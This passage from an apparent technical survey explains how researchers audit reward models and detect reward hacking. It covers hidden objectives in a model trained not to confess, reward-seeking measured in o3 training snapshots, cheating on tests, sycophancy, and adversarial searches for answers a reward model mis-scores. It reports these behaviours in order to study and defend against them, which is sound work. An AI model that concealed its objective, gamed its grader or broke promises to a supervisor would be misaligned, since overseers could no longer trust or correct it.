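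Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered that it aimed for high scores from reward models. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not discover this. This suggests that access to the weights and training data matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, so the result could also reflect that team's skill or luck.

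Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO. An automated judge counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and the training pairs contrasted the answers that exploited the most with those that exploited the fewest. A last round of DPO trained the model not to confess. Before that round, an automated interrogator could get the model to talk about its objective. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator had been given the objective.

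Two indirect methods also did worse than in the original study. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other has it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, these methods drew information about the biases from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but both essentially failed in the replication. An outsider who questions a model and finds no biases therefore has little reason to conclude that it has none.

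The replication also shows how a search for the reward behind a behaviour can fail. The researchers kept five of the biases out of the DPO data by discarding every example to which any of them applied. DPO still made the model exploit those five biases more often. One of the five was that reward models supposedly score Spanish answers higher when they contain colour words. An investigator who noticed stray colour words in the model's Spanish and searched the preference data for comparisons that favoured them would find none. The model had learned about this bias from the documents, and DPO on the other biases had apparently taught it to act on whatever it had learned about reward models from them.

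Looking inside the model was more productive. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. One feature was active at the words where the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population or recommended a film, and also on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature is active mainly on scientific and technical text. The researchers did not run an audit game themselves and are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

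*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) found many of the biases in the replication without asking the model about them. The method gives the trained model and its base model the same ordinary web text. At each position it records the tokens whose logits (the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities) have risen most, then counts which tokens appear most often. It usually uses 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each and the top 100 tokens at each position. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, and matched at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish text, the list included colour words.

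This is a good start for an auditor, but the researchers already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor could not tell from "Kotlin" which style of Kotlin code the model favours. A token's probability can also rise without a reward, since a model that has only read many documents about chocolate will also give the word a higher probability. The method also needs logits from both models, which a chat service does not provide.

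### Estimating a reward from the policy

Outsiders usually cannot rescore answers because they do not have the reward model. *Inverse reinforcement learning* may get around this by estimating the reward from the behaviour of a policy trained on it. It uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse, inferring that an answer probably scored well if training made it much more common.

With both models' probabilities, the calculation is the same as for the implied reward of a DPO model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, need only samples of text. For each prompt they take one answer from the trained model and four from its baseline, and they train a new scorer to guess which answer came from the trained model. The chance that it was answer $i$ is proportional to how much more probable training has made that answer. By the formula for the optimal policy,

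$$P(i) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\,r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels. An optimal scorer therefore learns $r/\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. If it scores one answer 5 points above another, the reward gap could be 0.5 if $\beta$ is 0.1, or 5 if $\beta$ is 1. An outsider who does not know $\beta$ can still recover the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps.

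Beigi and colleagues tested this on policies they had trained with five known reward models. In their results, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though in their introduction they claim at least 0.89 throughout. The reconstructed and original rewards ranked two answers in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases. When the researchers trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to the original policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time, which is close to an even split.

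They also used a sparse autoencoder to break the reconstructed reward down into features, then looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to the scores of known reward hacks. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, which represented wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. This step needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so the auditor must already know what it looks like.

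*Insights from the Inverse*, an earlier paper by Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), used far smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers trained them against a toxicity classifier, then fitted a new reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. The reconstructed rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the abstract says "up to 85%". The researchers sorted the outputs by toxicity before fitting the reward, but an outsider studying an unknown reward would not know which property to sort by.

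Joselowitz and colleagues also report that the reconstructions were slightly more accurate than the original classifier. This is useful for training a less toxic model but a drawback for an audit, because the auditor is looking for the original's mistakes and can't find them in a reconstruction that corrects them.

Even a better reconstruction could not identify a single reward, because many different rewards would produce the same policy. Both groups acknowledge this, and Beigi and colleagues aim only for a reward that explains how the policy changed. Such a reward combines the effects of everything that happened between the baseline and the trained model, so it cannot show whether the reward model mis-scored an answer or another signal outweighed its score. And if the policy learned a behaviour that nobody rewarded, the reconstruction will treat that behaviour as rewarded. Applied to ChatGPT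 without the Nerdy prompt, the method would presumably find a reward for mentioning goblins, although no such reward applied there.

Both methods also need outputs from the model before reinforcement learning, and the developer of a closed model may never release that version. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore most useful for forming hypotheses about open models. Someone with access to the actual reward can then check those hypotheses by rescoring.

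### Measuring whether a policy follows its grader

A policy can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what the user or developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests is reward hacking, but it may do so out of habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model can behave well for as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, in which case rescoring its answers would reveal nothing wrong.

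In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader and observe whether its behaviour changes to match. A belief here means a claim that the model acts on as well as recalls. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that treat the claim as fact, because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise a test. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI model responds, so the model cannot copy the behaviour from them.

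If a model reads that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer them too. To tell which, the researchers train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes, and the other learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses single quotes than the second. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

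They applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that users received. Across 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew between the early and late snapshots, whether the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of these alternatives were set against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. If later snapshots had merely become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

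In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Snapshot | Broke promise when grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
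|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. No grader scored the model in this test, and the documents about graders were fictional, so an investigator looking for a reward that reinforced those broken promises would not find one. The late snapshot's honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward, so a correct reward could make it behave well in training without making it honest when it expects a different grader or none.

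The researchers tested the measurement on models whose leanings they had reason to know. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before the cheating training to 86 after it for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The researchers also trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader.

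The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers did not repeat the run with a different reward, so they cannot say which part of the training was responsible. On an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero could mean that the model does not follow its grader, or only that it did not learn or recall the planted claim. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and a model may fail to recall a planted claim in the middle of a complicated task.

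## Testing a reward model directly

A reward model's developer, or anyone who downloads an open one, can give the model a prompt and an answer and read the score, so they don't need to infer the reward from a policy's behaviour. Some tests require only this, while others require hundreds of thousands of scores, a second reward model for comparison, or access to the model's internal activity.

### Benchmarks of labelled pairs

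The simplest test is whether the reward model correctly ranks a fixed set of answers for which people have already settled the right order. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues published the first public benchmark of this kind, *RewardBench*, in 2024. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one of them better for a reason a person can check, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The items cover ordinary chat, hard chat (where the worse answer often looks good but doesn't do what the prompt asked), safety and reasoning.

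A reward model's overall score can hide a serious weakness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 83.3% overall. That score is the average of 97.2% on chat, 85.4% on safety, 89.4% on reasoning and only 61.2% on hard chat, where random guessing would score 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so random guessing earns 25%. The prompts are new and come from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. The subjects include factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions. One group of items has several equally good answers, as when the prompt asks for a colour of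 the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model strongly favours one of them.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Part of that drop may come from the format. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat three wrong answers at once only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. (They usually aren't, so the true effect is smaller.)

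Developers also test reward models on comparisons held back from their own preference data, where scores are even lower. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. It matched the label in 63.3% of 512 held-out comparisons. The highest achievable score is well below 100% because annotators disagree. If they split 84/16 on every prompt, as the InstructGPT agreement rate would imply, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match only 84% of individual labels.

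RewardBench avoids much of this noise by choosing pairs with a checkable difference. The price is that it says little about tact or taste, which are the qualities that developers most need a learned reward for. It also gives the same credit for a narrow win as for a wide one. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a lead of 0.01 means that the trained policy gives the better answer 52% of the time, while a lead of 0.5 means 99.3%. (Whether a good benchmark score leads to a good policy is a further question.)

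### Changing one thing at a time

When a reward model fails a benchmark item, the two answers usually differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference caused the error. An auditor who suspects a particular feature can test it by writing pairs that differ only in that feature. For the warning in the egg recipe, they might take 200 plain answers, add the same advice to consult a professional to each, and average the change in score.

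People still have to judge which version is better, as they did in the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Auditors often have a language model do the rewriting, but it may also correct the grammar or make the tone warmer when it adds the warning. One remedy is to have the model write both versions, with and without the warning, so that both have its style.

The main limitation is that the auditor has to think of a feature before testing it. Pathmanathan and Huang prompted a chat model to vary answers along a list of attributes that might affect a reward model's scores. This turned up bad answers that scored too high, but it mostly failed to find good answers that scored too low. They attribute the failure to faults specific to a particular reward model, which no general list would contain.

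An auditor can also keep the answers fixed and change the prompt. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that does this, called Contrast Instructions. It pairs prompts that share most of their words but call for different answers. For example, one prompt might ask for three African countries with a coast and the other for three without. The reward model should score "Kenya, Ghana and Egypt" higher than "Chad, Mali and Niger" under the first prompt and reverse that ranking under the second.

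A reward model that ignored the prompt would favour the same list both times and so get exactly half the comparisons right. The test is therefore good at exposing models that reward how an answer looks more than how well it fits the question. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained in the standard way did far worse than ordinary people.

Auditors should compare the two lists' scores under each prompt, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

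### Comparison with human rankings

An auditor without labelled pairs may be able to use a ranking that people produced for another purpose. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chat models and vote for one. The site converted the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of $d$ points implies a win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so reward scores and Elo ratings can both be converted into predicted win rates.

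If model A leads model B by 100 Elo points, voters should prefer A's answers about 64% of the time. A reward model that scores A's answer higher in only 45% of cases overvalues B by the voters' standard. Zhu and colleagues found that reward models systematically overvalue the answers of certain policies. They used the ratings to correct the scores and build new preference data, and the corrected reward models did better on RewardBench's hard chat items.

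The comparison shows that the reward model scores B's answers too highly, but not which feature of them is responsible. The voters may also be wrong. If they and the reward model both overrate long answers, the two will agree and the test will not detect the error. The ratings are averages over whatever prompts the visitors chose, so a mismatch on an auditor's mathematics prompts could just mean that B is good at mathematics.

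Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, made a similar comparison with rankings of things instead of models. They used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and has them choose which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 subjects from 12,515 people. They then used ten open reward models to score each subject as an answer to the question of what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever.

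On average, the reward models agreed with each other more than with the public. Agreement was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the public. If there were no ties, these averages would mean that about 78% and 64% of pairs were ordered the same way.

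Visitors put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. The models preferred feelings and ideals. Five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first, and another chose "Sports bra". The largest gaps concerned sex and identity. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for the public and 5,913th on average for the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the public and 6,591st for the models.

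These visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question from the one given to the models. A low $\tau$ alone is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but a fall of more than 6,000 places for one group of people is harder to attribute to the wording.

### Scoring every one-word answer

All the tests so far depend on somebody choosing the answers. When answers are very short, an auditor can score every possible one instead. Christian and colleagues had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including words, word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Nine of the models came from the top 20 on RewardBench in January 2025,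 and the tenth was the best one with 2 billion parameters.

One developer built two of the models, one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity", followed by variants of "love" and "wonder". The Llama model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The models differed more in what they scored lowest, which was mostly slurs, obscenities and words for violence for the Gemma model and mostly fragments of code for the Llama model.

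Among the ten models, those with similar rankings on RewardBench tended to order the tokens similarly, but the underlying language model also predicted some of the similarity. A developer who replaces one high-ranking reward model with another may therefore change values as well as accuracy, and the benchmark rankings don't show the change in values.

#### The wording of the prompt

Replacing "greatest" with "best" made little difference to the scores. Replacing it with "worst" did not simply reverse the ranking, because many tokens, such as code, scored low on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. Those high scores are reasonable, since an evasive answer can suit either question.

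The question's wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. In eight of the ten models, when the question was about the greatest thing, scores rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. The question about the worst thing produced the opposite pattern on average, but only five models showed it. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only which answer is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. They did not test this by training a reward model on judgments of which answer is worse.

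They also report that common words score higher than rare ones, and suspect that this pattern comes from the underlying language model. However, positive words are more common in English, which could produce the same result. After they controlled for this, the effect was statistically significant in eight models for "worst", five for "greatest" and only two for "best". It seems to be real for some models and prompts, but not in general.

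#### Words for identity groups

Several words for groups of people scored extremely low. In the Llama model from the pair above, "homosexuals" received the second-lowest score in the entire vocabulary, at −11.31, compared with 3.36 for "freedom". Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear disproportionately in hateful text among the rejected answers in safety datasets. The reward model may then penalize the word itself. Hate-speech detectors have had the same problem with words such as "mosque".

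Strangeness alone cannot explain why "homosexuals" scored low as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Most of the vocabulary consists of even stranger answers, including thousands of meaningless fragments, and nearly all of them scored higher. Strangeness may still explain part of the low score, since "pathologist" scored as low as "blacks" in the Gemma model.

The opposite prompt helps to show whether the reward model has learned that a group is bad or penalises any mention of it. If the model had simply learned that the group is bad, the group's name should score well as the worst thing ever. In a search for the lowest-scoring short answers, however, "Jews" appeared in the results for both "greatest" and "worst", which is consistent with a penalty on any mention. A policy trained on such scores might avoid the subject instead of writing hateful things about it, a different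 fault that a test for hateful output would miss.

### Tracing values to the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been a coincidence, since it came from only two models and one question. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested it on a larger scale. They used 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two categories. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "friends" and "family", concern relationships. They scored the words under 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad ones.

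The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed under the negative prompts, as they should if they reflect what the models score as good. The differences were medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

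Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models from which developers had built these reward models. It appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the words, even in versions with no training beyond pretraining on general text. They also treated the difference between Llama and Gemma as an implied reward, by the same reasoning as in DPO, and examined which tokens that reward favours. The plain formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which gives large values to junk tokens. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, though both models would almost never write it.

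They therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y) + q(y)}{2}\,\big(\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. With this measure, the scrap of code scored almost zero, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". The researchers then compared every Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations.

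#### The controlled retraining

The public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so these results don't prove that the base model is the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. One dataset contained about 77,000 comparisons, and they took subsets of between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and scored the full vocabulary again.

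On the first dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Training on more data, roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, largely removed the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions. But a gap remained for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models, even after 100,000 comparisons.

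Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

This is good evidence that the choice of base model affects the scores, because the data and settings were the same. It doesn't isolate pretraining text as the cause, since Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B also differ in size, design and vocabulary. Pretraining is still the most likely source, because the contrast also appears in the versions that were only pretrained.

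The finding means that a developer cannot answer an objection to a reward by saying that the reward model merely reflects what annotators chose. Two models trained on the same annotators' comparisons can rank "freedom" and "love" differently, because the ranking depends on the base model when the comparisons leave it open.

### Do one-word answers reveal anything about long ones?

People rarely ask a chatbot for one word, and reward models learn mostly from much longer answers. But scoring every possible longer answer is infeasible, because the Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion answers of just two tokens. Christian and colleagues instead adapted a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from some text and repeatedly swaps single tokens, using the reward model's gradients to find the swaps most likely to raise or lower the score. Computing these gradients requires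 the model's weights.

The results for longer answers resembled the one-word results, with love and life among the best answers and strings of code among the worst. The 2026 paper cites this as preliminary evidence that the findings carry over to longer text.

The evidence is thin, because the search used only one reward model and most of the strings it found were ungrammatical. They show more about how the model scores strange text than how it scores ordinary paragraphs. Some results also changed with length. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, high-scoring answers included the claim that no universal best thing exists. Scores ranged from about −9.6 to 4.6 for single tokens and from about −17 to 9.7 for longer strings, so the single-token search had missed the most extreme answers.

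A reward model that prefers the word "freedom" also won't necessarily prefer essays that value freedom. A long answer's score may depend mainly on accuracy, structure and length, and hardly at all on one word. A direct test would compare full answers to practical questions, such as whether to move abroad for a job, that differ only in whether the advice stresses independence or family ties. If Llama and Gemma reward models disagreed about those pairs in the expected direction, the one-word finding would matter much more.

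Exhaustive scoring is thus better for finding possible faults than for confirming them. It can reveal a possible problem that nobody thought to look for, as with the words for identity groups, and controlled pairs can then show whether the problem also occurs in realistic text.

### Searching for mis-scored answers

The hardest faults to find are in long answers of a kind nobody has imagined. An auditor can train or steer a language model to look for them, but maximising the score is not enough, because many of the answers it finds will deserve their high scores. An automated search also needs a way to recognise bad answers without asking a person each time, and the three methods below do this in different ways.

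#### Adv-RM: disagreement with a second reward model

Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, use a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that the target model likes and the second one hates. If $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the other model's, both adjusted to the same scale, the policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - \text{a large penalty} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

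The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, which give a low score from the second model far more weight than a high score from the target. With $\lambda$ at 10 and the threshold at 0, an answer that scores 3 from the target and 1 from the second model gets −7 overall, while an answer that scores 1 and −2 gets 21. The search therefore passes over good answers that both models score highly.

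The training loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it needs scores from both reward models but not access to their internals. Afterwards, the researchers keep only the answers on which the disagreement is far outside its normal range. This filter matters because a small disagreement doesn't help identify bad answers. They found a correlation between disagreement and quality of −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among adversarial ones.

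The first test of Adv-RM used a setting where the results could be checked exactly. One large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for smaller ones. Under the strict test, an attack counted as a success if the small model rated the answer above average and the large one rated it far below the normal range. Adv-RM succeeded on 100% of the test prompts, while two older methods for fooling language classifiers succeeded on none. Without the threshold, Adv-RM's success rate on the training prompts fell from 93% to zero.

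The researchers then attacked three prominent public reward models and had four people judge 50 answer pairs for each method. The share of attacks that people confirmed and the faults the attacks exploited were as follows.

| Target | Confirmed by people | Example of a bad answer that scored highly |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
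| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Has no punctuation |

All three models had been among the best on RewardBench. Their faults differed, and an attack on one model rarely worked on another. An automated judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the gibberish fooled the judge too, which is a reason to keep people in the process.

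Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the preference data, each as the rejected answer in a pair, and trained a new reward model. They repeated the search and the training until the attack stopped working, which took two rounds. Policies could train on the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before they deteriorated. The fault had barely affected the reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers, and the repair raised that score only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

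Adv-RM doesn't need a list of suspected faults, but it does need a second reward model that doesn't share the target's mistakes. If both models overrate flattery, they won't disagree about a flattering answer, so the search isn't guided toward it. The full process, with two rounds, took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF on the same models.

#### REFORM: answers of a known kind

REFORM, a method by Pathmanathan and Huang, does not need a second reward model. They train one policy on the preference data, so that it writes the kind of answer annotators preferred, and another on the same data with the labels reversed. The first policy's answers should therefore be good and the second's bad. They then steer each policy towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

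REFORM steers the text one token at a time. At each step, it takes the good policy's five most likely next tokens, uses the reward model to score the unfinished answer with each of them, and picks a token that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. For the bad policy, it picks one that raises the score. REFORM keeps a good answer only if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a bad one only if it scores above the original preferred answer.

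In one REFORM example, a user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which the reward model scored at −1.21. The reward model gave 2.08 to the rejected answer in the training data, which described how to carry out the attack. The bad spelling might justify scoring the refusal below a clean one, but hardly below an answer that helps with the crime.

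The example also shows that REFORM can find departures from the preference labels but not mistakes in them. The preferred answer for that prompt described how to carry out an attack too, so the training data contained no refusal. REFORM bases its standard for a good answer on the preference data, so if the annotators favoured something harmful, the search will usually count similar answers as good.

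To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang generated new examples for only 5% of the training pairs, choosing those the model ranked most confidently. They added these examples to the data and retrained the model from scratch. They then tested it on answers that had been lengthened, or in which harmful words had been capitalised, repeated or misspelt. On average the new model lost less accuracy than the old one, although it did slightly worse with capitals. The version published a year later, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), reports an average gain in robustness of 35% to 45% across several models.

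The repair slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered answers, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data (three comparisons out of 512) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new examples alone took less compute but failed, with accuracy on BeaverTails of 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

#### Adversarial Reward Auditing: the model's internal activity

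Both methods so far judge the target reward model by its scores. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal representations. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers. Two answers can have the same score but very different lists, so the lists may distinguish a good answer from an exploit that scores equally well.

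The method trains two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The *Hacker* is a policy that writes high-scoring answers. The *Auditor* is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal list as input and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker is trained to maximize the reward score plus $0.5 \log A$. This added term barely lowers the total when the Auditor gives an answer 90%, but lowers it by 2.3 points at 1%. As the Hacker learns to evade detection, the Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers and on stored earlier ones that were hard to catch.

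The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine answers, Beigi and colleagues use the preferred answers in the preference data, after checking them against a measure suited to the task. For exploits they select from the Hacker's answers with the formula

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far the answer outscores the preferred one, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares directions in the internal representation. It is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.95, $S$ is only 0.1 and the answer may simply be very good. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.6 and the answer has probably earned its score in some other way.

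The researchers tried three familiar kinds of reward hacking: agreeing with a mistaken user, padding answers, and cheating on programming tests. They then collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21, a clearer separation than GPT-4 achieved by reading the text (0.78 and 0.34).

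In a second stage, developers can multiply the reward by a power of $A$ while training an ordinary policy. If they use $A^2$, a typical genuine answer keeps about 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps about 4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1% to 67.6%, while with the Auditor the rate ended at 36.4%. The rate of cheating on programming tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% without the Auditor and to 18.4% with it. The latter is still almost five times the starting rate.

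In the same experiments, Adv-RM left sycophancy at 47.6% and cheating at 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the errors that two reward models share when they learn from similar data. They developed one of the methods they compared, and they ran the comparison on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they used the Hacker's answers only to retrain the reward model, without the Auditor, sycophancy fell to 43.1%. Most of that benefit came from finding the bad answers.

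The Auditor has limited ability to detect kinds of exploit it was not trained on. When trained on sycophancy, it was fairly good at recognising padding, and vice versa. Transfer between either of these and cheating on programming tests was much weaker, with detection scores of 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. Anyone using it therefore needs to know roughly what kind of exploit to train it on. The method will also tend to miss exploits that resemble preferred answers internally, and faults that come from the preference data.

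The table lists the methods roughly in order of the access they need.

| Method | Access needed | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | Scores for a fixed set of answers | Wrong answers that outscore correct ones | Faults of taste, and faults in unusual answers |
| Controlled pairs | Scores for answers that the auditor writes | An undeserved bonus or penalty for a chosen feature | Features that nobody thought to test |
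| Contrast Instructions | Scores for the same answers under altered prompts | Scores that depend too little on the prompt | A bonus for a feature that both answers share |
| Comparison with human rankings (CHARM) | Scores for answers from many policies, and a public ranking | Policies or subjects that the model overvalues | Biases that the voters share |
| Exhaustive one-word scoring | Over 100,000 scores per prompt, so in practice the weights | Words with extreme scores, and differences between similar models | Faults that depend on sentences or arguments |
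| Adv-RM | Unlimited scores, a second reward model and computing power | Bad answers that only the target overrates | Errors that both reward models make |
| REFORM | Scores for unfinished answers, and the preference data | Good answers with low scores and bad ones with high scores | Mistakes in the preference data |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | The reward model's internal activity, and preference data | High-scoring exploits that look unusual internally | Exploits of an unfamiliar kind, or ones that resemble preferred answers |

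## What audit results cannot establish

A reward model can pass every test in the table above and still train a bad policy. Many different rewards may fit the same preference data. A reward model may also rank answers correctly but get the gaps between their scores wrong. Finally, training leads the policy to write answers that the auditor never tested.

### Different rewards that fit the same data

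With unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry formula determines the reward up to a harmless constant for each prompt. But real preference data cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and the features of those answers tend to occur together. As a result, rewards that would produce very different policies can fit the data equally well.

Suppose that in every comparison, the answer annotators preferred contained one more correct fact than its rival and was also 20 words longer. A reward model that gives a point per correct fact predicts these choices exactly as well as one that gives a point per 20 words, and so does any weighted average of the two. More comparisons of the same kind, including ones held back for testing, would not distinguish these models, because length and facts go together there too. If a policy then pads an answer with 20 words and no new facts,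 the fact-based model adds nothing to the reward, while the length-based model adds a point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that point multiplies the odds of the padded answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

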